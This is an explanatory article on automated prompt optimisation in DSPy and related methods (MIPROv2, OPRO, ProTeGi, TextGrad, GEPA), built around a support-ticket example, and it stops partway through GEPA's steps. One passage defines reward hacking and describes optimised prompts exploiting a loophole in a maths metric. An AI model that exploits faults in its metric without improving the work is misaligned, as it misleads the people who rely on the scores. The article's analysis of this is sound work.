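# Automated prompt and pipeline optimisation against a human-supplied metric

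## What a prompt optimiser is given and what it returns

A prompt optimiser searches for text that, when given to a language model, makes it do a task well. People supply software that calls the model, some examples of the task and a function that scores the results. The optimiser runs the software with many versions of the text and returns the version with the highest average score. DSPy, an open-source Python framework that began at Stanford, has a widely used collection of optimisers. Its home page lists Databricks, Shopify and Dropbox among the companies that run it in production.

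Prompt optimisers exist because wording affects how well a model performs, and people are poor at predicting the effect. A phrasing that suits one model may not suit another, and developers can only find out by running it. They have mostly relied on trial and error, which *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) compares to setting a classifier's weights by hand.

### A support desk as an example

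Consider a company that wants software to handle its support tickets. The software reads a ticket, picks the team that should deal with it, and drafts a reply. Both steps call a language model, each with its own prompt, and a few lines of ordinary code carry the result of the first step to the second. Software like this, which reaches its result through one or more calls to a language model joined by ordinary code, is a *language-model program*. A *module* is one step of it, with its own prompt. In DSPy the whole program is short:

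```python
class Route(dspy.Signature):
    """Choose the team that should handle the ticket."""
    ticket: str = dspy.InputField()
    team: Literal["billing", "technical", "accounts"] = dspy.OutputField()

class Draft(dspy.Signature):
    """Draft a reply to the customer."""
    ticket: str = dspy.InputField()
    team: str = dspy.InputField()
    reply: str = dspy.OutputField()

class Support(dspy.Module):
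    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.route = dspy.Predict(Route)
        self.draft = dspy.Predict(Draft)

    def forward(self, ticket):
        team = self.route(ticket=ticket).team
        reply = self.draft(ticket=ticket, team=team).reply
        return dspy.Prediction(team=team, reply=reply)
```

`Route` and `Draft` are signatures. Each declares a module's inputs and outputs, and DSPy builds the prompt from that declaration. The sentence in triple quotes is the module's *instruction*, which tells the model what to do. A prompt can also hold *demonstrations*, which are example inputs with their outputs, such as a complaint about a double charge with the answer "billing". Neither module has any demonstrations yet. The `forward` method is ordinary code and could also contain loops, conditions or a call to a search engine.

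The *metric* is the function, written or chosen by people, that scores the program's output on one example. This company gives 0.8 for sending the ticket to the right team and 0.2 for a reply that follows company policy:

```python
class PolicyCheck(dspy.Signature):
    """Decide whether the reply follows the policy."""
    policy: str = dspy.InputField()
    reply: str = dspy.InputField()
    follows: bool = dspy.OutputField()

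judge = dspy.Predict(PolicyCheck)

def ticket_metric(example, pred, trace=None):
    routed = pred.team == example.team
    follows = judge(policy=POLICY, reply=pred.reply).follows
    return 0.8 * routed + 0.2 * follows
```

The routing score compares the program's choice with a label that a person attached to the ticket. The reply can't be scored this way because many different replies would be acceptable, so a language model, called a *model judge*, reads the policy and the reply and gives a verdict. The judge runs on the same default model as the program unless the developer assigns it a separate one. DSPy's *Building metrics for evaluation and optimization* adds a third common kind of check, a rule in plain code, such as one that counts the syllables of a haiku.

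According to DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation*, a metric can be any Python function that takes the example and the output and returns a number or a true/false value. The page also describes two conventions that affect what the average score means. First, if the metric crashes on an example, the evaluation code records 0.0 by default, so a bug in the scoring code counts as a bad answer from the program. Second, some of the built-in judges grade more coarsely during a search. SemanticF1, for example, has a model estimate how well an output matches a reference answer. It returns the full fraction when a developer evaluates a program, but only pass or fail, at a threshold of 0.66, when an optimiser passes it a trace.

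A *trace* is the record of a run's intermediate inputs and outputs. For one ticket, it holds the text given to `Route`, the team `Route` returned, the input to `Draft` and the reply `Draft` produced. The run itself is a *rollout*. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) counts the scoring as part of the rollout, which is sensible when a judge does the scoring, because each score then requires another model call.

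### The objective

A *candidate* is one complete setting of everything the optimiser may change. In the ticket program that could mean both instructions and both sets of demonstrations. Write program_p for the program under candidate p, x for an input, and y for whatever the metric needs in order to judge the output (here, the correct team). Over n examples the optimiser looks for

```
p* = argmax_p  (1/n) · Σ metric(program_p(x), y)
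```

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula in different notation. Suppose that, on 100 tickets, candidate A routes 90 correctly and writes 50 replies within policy, while candidate B routes 85 correctly and writes 80 within policy. A scores 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82, and B scores 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.84, so the optimiser ranks B higher. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, it would rank A higher.

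Nobody can solve this exactly. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues list the obstacles: an instruction can be any string, developers usually have few examples and can make only a few model calls, and they often cannot see inside the model to calculate which change would help. The metric also scores only the final output, so the average score does not show which step caused a failure. If a reply breaks policy, the drafting instruction may be at fault, or `Route` may have sent the ticket to the wrong team, so that `Draft` wrote the reply on that team's behalf. Practical optimisers therefore test a limited number of candidates and return the best one they find, which may not be the best possible.

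Agrawal and colleagues define the aim slightly differently, as the highest *expected* score on tasks of the same kind, including unseen ones, within a maximum number of rollouts. The company wants this too, because it needs a program that works on new tickets as well as last month's. But an optimiser can score candidates only on the examples it has. If it tries fifty candidates on the same hundred tickets, the winner's lead will probably be partly due to luck with those tickets.

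Developers guard against this by splitting the examples. The optimiser runs the program on the *training set* to collect demonstrations and find failures, then compares candidates on the *validation set* to choose one. The developer keeps the *test set* out of the search and uses it for the final measurement. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) splits 100, 200 or 300 examples equally between training and validation and keeps a separate test set for the winning prompt. Khattab and colleagues instead chose among candidates on the training examples in their experiment on questions that require facts from several documents, so only the test examples were new.

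The examples need only the labels that the metric uses. The ticket metric needs the correct team for each ticket but not a reference reply, and a metric that uses no labels needs only the inputs. The intermediate steps of a longer program do not need labels either.

### What may change and what stays fixed

| Part | In the ticket program | Does the optimiser change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The sentences in `Route` and `Draft` | Yes, in many optimisers |
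| Demonstrations | Sample tickets with teams and replies | Yes, in many optimisers |
| Model weights | The parameters of the model that runs the program | In some optimisers |
| Program structure | `Route` first, then `Draft` | Rarely |
| Examples | The tickets and their correct teams | No |
| Metric | The 0.8/0.2 rule, the judge and the policy text | No |
| Budget | The number of candidates or rollouts | No |

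According to DSPy's *Optimizers*, the first three rows are the only parts that can be tuned, and each optimiser tunes one or two of them. An optimiser that changes only prompts works with any model, including one that a company rents out over the internet, whereas changing weights requires a model whose owner allows others to train it. The entry for structure is "rarely" rather than "never" because DSPy can build an ensemble if the developer asks for one. Khattab and colleagues had it build several optimised copies of a program, run them side by side and take a majority vote.

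The metric stays fixed during a run. The optimiser calls the metric function and gets back a number and, for some optimisers, a written comment. No step of the search edits the scoring code, the 0.8 and the 0.2, the judge's prompt or the policy, but the developer can change all of these between runs. The developer can even optimise the judge, because DSPy treats a judge as a program like any other. That is a separate search, and people have to supply another metric for it.

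A fixed metric can still reward behaviour its writers did not anticipate. Khattab and colleagues tested a program for school maths problems whose only output was an answer, with no field for reasoning. Their metric extracted the final number from that answer and ignored everything before it. The optimised prompts led the model to write its reasoning in the answer field first, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on the test set rose from 25.2% to 61.7%. This loophole was harmless because the extra text helped the model get the sums right. Exploiting a fault in the metric without improving the work is called *reward hacking*.

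### What comes back

With the program, the metric and the examples in place, a developer starts the search in a few lines:

```python
optimizer = dspy.MIPROv2(metric=ticket_metric, metric_threshold=1.0, auto="light")
optimized = optimizer.compile(Support(), trainset=train, valset=val)
optimized.save("support.json")
```

MIPROv2 is one of DSPy's optimisers, and `auto="light"` gives it a small budget. With the threshold at 1.0, only runs with a full score can become demonstrations. The optimiser can use two models. The *task model* runs the ticket program, and a *proposer model*, often a stronger one, writes new instructions to test. The cost depends on the models, the data and the settings. According to DSPy's documentation, a typical simple optimisation run costs about two US dollars and takes about ten minutes, but more thorough optimisers can cost hundreds of dollars, according to its guide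 to choosing one.

`compile` returns a new copy of the program and leaves the original untouched. The saved file is plain text that anyone can open, and DSPy's *Saving and loading* lists the rewritten instructions and the demonstrations among its contents. For the ticket program it might look like this, shortened and with invented wording:

```json
{
  "route": {
    "signature": {"instructions": "Read the whole ticket before choosing a team. Choose by what must be fixed, not by the words the customer uses. A customer who cannot log in to pay a bill has an accounts problem, not a billing problem. ..."},
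    "demos": [{"ticket": "You charged me twice in March.", "team": "billing"}]
  },
  "draft": {
    "signature": {"instructions": "Reply in under 120 words. Name the team that will follow up. Do not promise a refund or a date. ..."},
    "demos": []
  }
}
```

DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, an undated tutorial, starts from the instruction "Write a classical haiku given the provided inputs." and gets back a page of requirements. The metric checks, among other things, the number of lines and syllables, the tense, the use of the first person, the number of adjectives and articles, and whether the poem repeats its input words. Nearly every one of these checks reappears in the new prompt as an instruction to the model. The prompt also contains advice that matches no check, such as pairing a man-made image with a sign of the season. By DSPy's own measurement, the score of the small model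 gpt-5.4-nano rose from 78.1% to 90.1%, above the 82.4% of the larger gpt-5.4 without optimisation. The higher score means that the poems agree more closely with the metric's checks, and the tutorial has no figures on whether they improved in any other way.

### Where the idea came from

Automatic search for prompt text is older than DSPy. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, wanted to measure what two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, had learned in training, and found hand-written prompts unreliable for this. Their method adds a few words to every input. It uses the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes in the input would affect the output, to estimate which replacement words would most raise the probability of the right answer. It then tests the most promising ones and keeps the best. For judging whether a film review was positive, the best prompt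 for RoBERTa contained the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". It reached 91.4% accuracy, against 85.2% for the researchers' own prompt. But computing gradients requires access to the model's internals, and companies increasingly offered their models through interfaces that don't provide it. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, used a language model to write the candidates instead. Their Automatic Prompt Engineer gives a model a few example inputs and outputs, has it propose instructions that would connect them, scores each proposal and keeps the best. On 24 short language tasks with OpenAI's InstructGPT, its instructions averaged 0.810 in the paper's tests, against 0.749 for those of human prompt writers (both are means of the middle half of the results).

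Both methods looked for a single prompt for a single model call. In October 2023 Khattab and colleagues extended the search to whole programs with DSPy, which built on their Demonstrate–Search–Predict framework of the year before. DSPy was modelled on PyTorch, in which programmers arrange the layers of a neural network and an optimiser sets their numerical weights. In DSPy the programmer arranges modules, and an optimiser (called a "teleprompter" in the paper) sets the prompts or the weights. Programs with several steps are harder to optimise because nobody has correct answers for the intermediate steps. The 2023 optimisers therefore ran the entire program on training inputs and, whenever the metric accepted the final output, used each step of that run as a worked example, or demonstration, for its module. These first optimisers concentrated on demonstrations, and in 2024 Opsahl-Ong and colleagues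 added a joint search over the instructions of several modules.

DSPy's project page expands the name as "Declarative Self-improving Python". The 2024 version of the page also offered "Declarative Self-improving Language Programs, pythonically", and described it as a backronym, a phrase made up to fit existing letters. "Declarative" refers to the signatures, in which the developer declares what a step should do and leaves the prompting to the framework. "Self-improving" means that the framework uses a program's own successful runs to improve its prompts. For example, if the ticket program sends a complaint about a double charge to billing and drafts an acceptable reply, that run can become a demonstration for both modules.

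Developers can run a second round in which the optimised program supplies the demonstrations. In the maths experiment of Khattab and colleagues, the first round raised GPT-3.5's score on the development examples from 24.0% to 44.0%, and the second raised it to 64.7%. The first round helped the second only through the demonstrations. A ticket program that has learned to route better is no better at searching for prompts, and the developer still starts each round, with the same search procedure and metric.

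## Optimisers that search by score alone

Many of DSPy's optimisers receive only the metric's score for each candidate. If a ticket scores 0.8, such an optimiser gets no information that the reply promised a refund, even if the model judge could have explained this. GEPA can use a written explanation, but the instruction optimisers COPRO and MIPROv2 use only the score, according to DSPy. They search for better prompts by trying candidates and comparing their scores.

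### Demonstrations from successful runs

BootstrapFewShot writes no new instructions. It is one of the 2023 optimisers that turn a program's successful runs into demonstrations. The program that makes these runs is the *teacher*. DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* gives the procedure:

1. The optimiser sets up the teacher. By default this is a copy of the developer's own program with up to 16 labelled training examples in its prompts. The developer can supply a different teacher, such as one that uses a stronger model.
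2. It picks a training example, removes that example from the teacher's prompts so that the teacher can't copy the answer, and runs the teacher.
3. It gives the output and the trace to the metric. If the run fails, the optimiser can try the same example again, but the default is a single attempt.
4. If the run passes, the optimiser cuts the trace into separate demonstrations, one for each module call.
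5. It puts up to four of these demonstrations in each module's prompt and fills the remaining places, up to 16 in total, with labelled examples.

In the ticket program, the labelled tickets contain no replies, so only successful runs can give `Draft` a complete example.

If a metric returns a number and the developer sets no threshold, DSPy passes every run with a nonzero score, because it converts the score to true or false and Python treats every number except zero as true. Under the company's metric, a ticket that goes to the wrong team but gets a reply within policy scores 0.2, so the run would pass and `Route` would receive a demonstration of bad routing. A threshold of 1.0 prevents this.

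A threshold does not catch a faulty earlier step when the final output is right. In a program that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, one module writes a search query and another reads the passages and answers. For a question about the capital of Australia, the first module might write a useless query and the second might answer "Canberra" from memory. The answer matches the label, so the useless query becomes a demonstration of how to search. Guessing can also produce a match. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested a program in which a model writes three opinions on whether a patient has heart disease and a final module answers yes or no. With only two possible answers, the final answer will often be right even when the opinions are badly reasoned. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues state explicitly that their procedure assumes the whole trace is correct if the output scores high enough.

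A stricter metric can inspect the steps. During bootstrapping, DSPy passes the metric a list with one entry for each module call, containing the module, its inputs and its outputs. This function adapts two examples from DSPy's *Metrics*:

```python
def answer_with_evidence(example, pred, trace=None):
    correct = pred.answer.lower() == example.answer.lower()
    found = any(pred.answer.lower() in p.lower() for p in pred.context)
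    if trace is None:                      # measuring a program
        return (correct + found) / 2
    queries = [out.query for _, _, out in trace if "query" in out]
    no_repeats = len(set(queries)) == len(queries)
    return correct and found and no_repeats   # choosing demonstrations
```

When a developer evaluates a program, the function gives half a point for a correct answer and half for an answer that appears in a retrieved passage. When BootstrapFewShot is choosing demonstrations, a run must meet both conditions and must not repeat a search query. The Canberra run would now fail unless an irrelevant passage happened to mention Canberra, but someone has to think of and write each such check.

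A stricter metric also yields fewer demonstrations, because fewer runs pass. Khattab and colleagues report that a program with well-chosen steps can typically find at least a few passing runs, and that developers can bootstrap again from those if necessary. Randomness in the metric is harder to handle. If a model judge gives different verdicts on the same reply, the choice of demonstrations depends partly on chance. DSPy's advice is to make metrics deterministic where possible and otherwise to compare several sets of demonstrations on separate data.

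### Random search over demonstration sets

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that the same program's score varied widely depending on which runs the prompt included as demonstrations. They infer that good demonstrations convey how to reason about a task as well as the format of the answer.

BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch builds many sets of demonstrations. For each set, it shuffles the training examples and draws a random number of successful runs per module, between one and the developer's maximum. It then runs the program with each set on the validation examples and returns the version with the highest average score. The default number of candidate programs is 16. The comparison always includes the program with no demonstrations, the program with labelled examples only, and one bootstrapped version with the training examples in their original order. If demonstrations make the program worse,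 the search can return the version without them.

Khattab and colleagues typically tested 10 to 20 candidates on 150 to 300 examples, which meant running the program a few thousand times. They could do this in parallel, so a search took minutes or tens of minutes. If a developer supplies no validation set, the comparison is weaker because DSPy scores the candidates on the training set, including examples it has just copied into the prompts.

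Random search makes little use of what it finds. If the fifth set scores very well, this has no effect on the sixth.

### New instructions from a list of scores

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, used earlier scores to guide later attempts. Their method, Optimization by PROmpting or OPRO, gives a proposer model a list of instructions with their scores and asks for a better one. For a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, the proposer's prompt contained:

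- the 20 best instructions so far, in order from the lowest score to the highest
- three training problems, with a marker where the new instruction would go
- a request for an instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

At each step, the researchers called the proposer eight times, scored each new instruction on a fixed sample of about 260 problems, and added it to the list. The default was 200 steps, so a full run could require more than 400,000 model calls for scoring alone.

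In one run, Google's PaLM 2-L was the task model and an instruction-tuned version of it was the proposer. The starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", had an accuracy of 60.5% on the sample. By step 6 the proposer had written "Let's do the math!", which reached 78.2%. At step 107 it wrote "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which reached 80.2%. Much of the gain came by step 6, so a developer with a small budget could have stopped there.

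The proposer has to infer from the list what makes an instruction good. To test whether language models can make this kind of inference, Yang and colleagues also gave them numerical problems. In one, the models had to fit a straight line by proposing its slope and intercept, using only their earlier guesses and the resulting errors. If the error fell as the guess moved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models tested to try (8, 4) next. GPT-4 also found the shortest route through 10 points in all five test problems, but none of the three models ever found it with 50 points.

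An instruction's score changes less predictably with its wording than a fitted line's error does with its slope and intercept. With PaLM 2-L on the GSM8K test problems, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but an instruction that combined the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", scored 49.4%. A proposer that merges two good instructions may produce a bad one. Yang and colleagues give this sensitivity as a reason for generating several instructions at each step.

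### One score for several modules

OPRO assumes that each score belongs to one instruction. In the ticket program, each score belongs to two. Suppose the proposer writes a new instruction for both modules, and suppose for simplicity that the quality of the replies does not depend on the routing:

| `Route` instruction | `Draft` instruction | Correct team | Reply within policy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
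| Old | Old | 80% | 60% | 0.76 |
| New | New | 85% | 40% | 0.76 |
| New | Old | 85% | 60% | 0.80 |
| Old | New | 80% | 40% | 0.72 |

An optimiser that tests only the first two rows finds no difference in score. The single score doesn't show that it has a better routing instruction and a worse drafting instruction. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues use the term *credit assignment* for working out which part raised or lowered the score. This company's metric calculates routing and policy separately before adding them, so a developer could at least print the two figures. A developer can't do this for intermediate steps that have no labels.

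The simplest way to extend OPRO to several modules is to give every instruction the whole program's score, without working out which module was responsible for it. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues did this, keeping a separate list of instructions and scores for each module. In the example, the better routing instruction would be listed with 0.76, the same score as the old one. They also considered showing the proposer all the modules' instructions together and letting it judge which one was responsible. This was more complicated and did not seem to improve the results.

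DSPy's COPRO uses coordinate ascent, which changes one module at a time and holds the rest of the program fixed. It would select the new routing instruction, which scores 0.80 with the old drafting instruction in place, and reject the new drafting instruction. By default, COPRO generates 10 instructions per module in each of three rounds. For the ticket program, that makes 2 × 10 × 3 = 60 instructions, or 6,000 rollouts on 100 tickets. According to *dspy optimizers explained*, a guide from the software vendor Future AGI, COPRO passes the best attempts of each round back to the proposer, much as OPRO does.

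Coordinate ascent, which changes one module at a time, fails when two changes help only in combination. In the question-answering program, better search queries won't raise the score if the answering module doesn't use the retrieved passages, so coordinate ascent might discard those queries before it changes the answering module. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tried a coordinate-ascent version of OPRO in early experiments, found it no more effective than the alternatives and much slower, and left it out of their main comparison.

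### MIPROv2

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' optimiser, MIPRO, separates writing instructions from credit assignment. A proposer model drafts all the instructions at the start, and a statistical model then searches for the best combination. The current version in DSPy is MIPROv2, and its documentation describes the same three stages as the paper.

**Collecting demonstrations.** MIPRO runs the program on training examples and keeps the runs that pass the metric, as BootstrapFewShot does. It assembles several alternative sets of demonstrations for each module.

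**Drafting instructions.** The proposer reads the training examples in batches, notes patterns and condenses its notes into two or three sentences. It also reads the program's code and describes what the program does. To draft an instruction for each module, it then receives both summaries, the code, some successful runs, the existing instruction and a tip. The tips come from a short list and include keeping the instruction simple or giving the model a persona.

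The paper does not list the metric's code among the proposer's inputs. The runs that passed give the proposer some indication of what the metric rewards, but it cannot see the 0.8 and the 0.2. Nobody checks the summaries. The summary for an iris classification task ended with "Is this correct? Can I improve this?", and the proposer received it unedited.

Some drafts stick too closely to the runs that the proposer has read. In one instruction-only run on ScoNe, a set of logic puzzles about negation, the winning instruction described a detective and a suspect wearing gloves. It scored 65.4 on the training data, against 57.0 for the original prompt. The researchers suggest that the detective story may in effect be a demonstration, or that the search may have been too weak at credit assignment to remove it. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article,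 a similar draft told the search module to look for the director of one particular film. It scored slightly below the original, and the optimiser chose a general instruction instead. The optimiser has no rule against odd instructions, so whether it keeps one depends on the score.

**Searching for a combination.** Suppose that MIPRO has 10 instructions and 10 demonstration sets for each of the two ticket modules. It must make four choices with 10 options each, so there are

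```
10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations
```

Testing all 10,000 combinations of instructions and demonstration sets on 100 tickets would take a million rollouts. The number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the program. One of the researchers' programs, which finds evidence for checking claims, has four modules. With 10 instructions and 10 demonstration sets per module, it had 100 million combinations, but the budget was equivalent to only 20 full evaluations.

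MIPRO therefore tests a small number of combinations and uses a *surrogate model* to decide which to test next. A surrogate model is a cheap statistical model that predicts scores from earlier results. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues use a tree-structured Parzen estimator, which divides the past trials into a high-scoring group and the rest. In simplified form, it calculates for each option

```
         share of high-scoring trials that used the option
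ratio =  -------------------------------------------------
             share of other trials that used the option
```

and favours options with a high ratio in later trials. Say that after 40 trials, `Route`'s third instruction appears in 5 of the best 10 and in 3 of the other 30. Its ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, so it will come up more often from then on. All options start out equal.

This helps with credit assignment because the third instruction has by then been run with many drafting instructions, good and bad, whose effects partly cancel out. The paper's estimator also models options jointly, so it can detect that an instruction works well only with a certain set of demonstrations. With so few trials, the estimates are still rough.

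MIPRO scores each combination on a small random batch of examples so that it can run more trials. These scores are noisy. In a batch of 25 tickets, one misrouted ticket lowers the average by 0.032, and a batch may happen to contain several difficult tickets. MIPRO therefore regularly runs the combination with the best average so far on the full set, and at the end it returns the best of the fully evaluated combinations. With 40 batches of 25 tickets and a full evaluation after every 10 batches, the ticket program would need 40 × 25 + 4 × 100 = 1,400 rollouts, compared with a million for the exhaustive search. On HotPotQA, MIPRO ran about 300 small-batch trials on a budget equivalent to 50 full evaluations.

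The surrogate model can only choose among instructions that have already been drafted. If none of the 10 drafting instructions forbids promising a refund, running more trials won't produce one that does. Unlike OPRO, MIPRO cannot write new instructions in response to scores, a trade-off made for better credit assignment. A developer can get new drafts by running MIPROv2 again on its own result.

The proposer may also fail to discover a rule that nobody has written down. To study this, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues added arbitrary formatting rules to HotPotQA. For example, an answer naming a person had to be in lower case, and a date had to end with "Peace!". They put these rules in the starting instruction because their optimisers could not yet infer all the rules of a task. Most of their experiments used GPT-3.5 as the proposer, and a current model might well infer more. But a metric that returns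 only a number doesn't show which rule an answer broke, so it is still sensible for developers to write down the rules they know.

### Training the weights with the same metric

A run that passes the metric can also serve as training data for the model. BootstrapFinetune uses it this way. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, describe their version step by step:

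1. Run the program on all the training examples.
2. Keep the traces that led to a correct final output.
3. Extract the prompt and the response of every module call.
4. Replace each prompt with a plain version that has no optimised text.
5. Combine the pairs from all modules into one dataset.
6. Train the model on this dataset.
7. Return the program with the trained model in every module.

The researchers trained with LoRA, a method that adds a small number of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This produced a single model trained on every step of the program. DSPy can also train a separate model for each module.

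The filter is the same as in BootstrapFewShot and has the same weakness, because a useless search query that preceded a correct answer goes into the training data. The bad example is also harder to notice afterwards, since a developer can open a saved prompt and delete a bad demonstration but can't do that with weights.

The filter can work without labels. Khattab and colleagues trained T5-Large, a small model with 770 million parameters, on runs from a teacher that used Llama 2 13B. Of the 1,000 questions, 800 had no answers attached. DSPy's example code for this kind of training accepts a run if its answer appears in one of the retrieved passages. Such a metric lets developers use far more data, but it also accepts wrong answers that appear in a passage.

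If hardly any runs pass, there is almost nothing to train the weights on. Soylu and colleagues had this problem with Llama 2 7B on the iris task, where the model with its plain prompt got none of the test flowers right, so they could not start with weight training. Their method, BetterTogether, first optimises the prompts so that more runs pass, then trains the weights on those runs, and then optimises the prompts again for the changed model.

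With Llama 2 on the iris task, accuracy rose from 0% to 56.7% after the first prompt search, fell to 26.7% after weight training and rose to 65.3% after the second prompt search. These are averages over three runs on a test set of about 50 flowers, so the exact values mean little, but the drop after weight training is large. Across three models and three tasks, some combination of prompt search and weight training gave the best result in seven of nine cases. No single order was consistently best, and the researchers say they do not yet understand why both steps are important.

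The 2024 BetterTogether algorithm returned whatever its last step produced. DSPy's current version lets the developer chain any optimisers in any order, scores the program on validation data after every step, and returns the highest-scoring program, which may be the one the developer started with.

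## Optimisers that rewrite prompts from written feedback

Unlike COPRO and MIPROv2, some optimisers give a language model written feedback on what went wrong and ask it to fix the prompt. In the earliest of these, a model writes the feedback after looking at failed examples. In GEPA, the metric can supply the feedback, so the people who write the metric can have it return an explanation along with the score.

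### Criticism in place of gradients

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, describe a method called ProTeGi. It improves a single prompt for a classification task, such as spotting messages that try to make a chatbot break its own rules. In their experiments, each round went as follows:

1. Run the current prompt on 64 training examples and collect the wrong answers.
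2. Show a model the prompt and four of the errors, and ask for four descriptions of what is wrong with the prompt.
3. For each description, ask the model to edit the prompt so as to fix the problem.
4. Ask for two paraphrases of every edited prompt.
5. Estimate the scores of the new prompts and carry the best four into the next round.

Four errors therefore produce 4 edited prompts and 8 paraphrases, or 12 new prompts. Keeping several prompts alive from round to round is a technique called beam search. On the chatbot task, it reached an F1 score of 0.85, against 0.82 when the researchers kept only the best prompt each time. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses.)

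ProTeGi saves model calls by testing unpromising prompts less. It treats each prompt as a slot machine with an unknown payout and each test on a random batch of examples as a pull of the lever. One of the rules the researchers tried always tests the prompt with the highest value of

```
average score so far + c · √( log t / number of tests of this prompt )
```

where t counts the steps so far and c is a constant. A prompt gets another test if it has scored well or if it has had few tests, so a clearly bad one drops out early.

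The metric in these experiments returned only the F1 score, so the model had to write the criticisms itself, working out from failed examples what was wrong with the prompt. Pryzant and colleagues call these criticisms "gradients", by analogy with neural network training. There, the gradient indicates how to change each weight to increase the error, and the training algorithm moves the weights the opposite way. Similarly, ProTeGi's criticism describes what makes the prompt bad, and the edit is supposed to fix it. With a January 2023 version of GPT-3.5, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by an average of 15.3% across four classification tasks. It beat a search that only paraphrased prompts by 3.9%, so the criticism helped, but much of the gain was available without it.

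Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extended the idea to programs with several steps. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works out the gradients layer by layer towards the input. TextGrad does the same with criticism. Suppose that the ticket program's reply promises a refund and the judge objects:

1. A model reads the reply and the judge's objection, and explains how the reply should change. It should not promise a refund.
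2. The model then reads the call that produced the reply, together with this criticism, and explains how `Draft`'s instruction should change. It may also find fault with the other input to that call, the team that `Route` chose.
3. Any criticism of the team goes back through the earlier call to `Route`'s instruction.
4. A model rewrites each instruction in the light of the criticism that has reached it.

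TextGrad makes at most one extra model call per round for each link between two values in the program. If several tickets produce criticism of the same instruction, TextGrad joins the criticisms into one text. The original criticism can come from a model judge, unit tests or a scientific simulator. TextGrad can also revise a single answer, such as the code for one programming problem, which produces a better answer but no reusable prompt.

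In one of the paper's GPT-3.5 examples, the original prompt instructs the model to think step by step and answer in a fixed format. The rewritten prompt instructs it to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities and double-check the total. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

TextGrad addresses the credit-assignment problem by having a model read what each step did and judge where the fault lies. The model can misjudge this. If `Route` sent a login problem to billing and `Draft` then offered a refund, the model might criticise only `Draft`, and the new instruction for `Draft` would not help with the next misrouted ticket.

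### A test of the analogy

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that they use gradients as a metaphor. A neural network gets worse when trained towards wrong answers, and starts to memorise its examples when trained too long on a few of them. If the metaphor holds, prompts should do the same. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*.

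The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three sets of problems: expert-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with made-up operators. Each run went through 30 training questions once, three at a time. In the "naive" runs, the new prompt always replaced the old one. In the "validated" runs, the optimiser wrote three new prompts, tried them on 50 validation questions, and switched only if the best one beat the current prompt. The researchers then changed one part of the procedure at a time.

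| Change | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One request for a better prompt, instead of separate steps for criticising the answer, criticising the prompt and editing it | Lower on the logic puzzles in naive runs; no significant difference elsewhere |
| Wrong answers in the feedback | No significant drop on any set |
| No correct answers in the feedback | Lower on the logic puzzles in naive runs; no significant drop elsewhere |
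| Validated instead of naive selection | No significant gain |
| No training examples, only a request to improve the prompt | Better than the starting prompt on science and arithmetic |
| No training examples, only a request to rephrase the prompt | No significant gain |

The result for wrong answers most damages the analogy. For the arithmetic problems, the researchers added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the true answer, and the optimiser still produced prompts that did about as well as those from correct answers. Longer training did not fit the analogy either, since accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one. When the answers were consistently wrong, the model did not learn to give them.

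Melcer and colleagues think the feedback mostly teaches general habits, such as reasoning before answering, keeping within the length limit or not giving up by answering "unknown". A model can learn these habits from a wrong answer nearly as well as from a right one. This would also explain why simply asking for a better prompt worked, even without examples.

Some of these null results are weak. Each version had 30 naive runs but only 5 validated ones, because validation uses so many tokens. The researchers calculated that their test for harm from wrong answers had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect in the naive runs and a 12% chance in the validated runs. The test could have missed a moderate loss in either set. An exploratory comparison did find some harm on the arithmetic problems when the validation answers were wrong as well as the training answers. That makes sense, since validation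 answers determine which prompt is kept, whereas training answers only influence what the model writes.

A follow-up on the logic puzzles used feedback from a model critic. Choosing the best of five new prompts gave significantly better results than naive selection, but testing a single new prompt and rejecting it if it was worse did not. The benefit of validation seems to have come mainly from having more attempts to choose from.

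The methods still usually improved on the starting prompt, and with correct answers in the feedback they beat the bare request for improvement on the logic puzzles and the arithmetic. Melcer and colleagues tested only one model and programs with a single prompt, so they did not test whether criticism can usefully be passed back through several modules. Wrong answers were harmless in these tests, but they may not be on tasks like the support desk. Claude can already do arithmetic, but it can't work out on its own which team at this company deals with login problems. If the labels are the only source of that rule, wrong labels will probably lead to a wrong rule.

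### GEPA, step by step

GEPA does not depend on the gradient analogy. A proposer model reads the evidence and writes a new instruction in one step, much like the one-request version that did about as well in most of Melcer and colleagues' comparisons. The rest of the algorithm decides which program to improve next and which changes to keep. As Agrawal and colleagues describe it, GEPA:

1. runs the starting program on every validation example and records the scores
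2. chooses a *parent* from the pool of programs found so far
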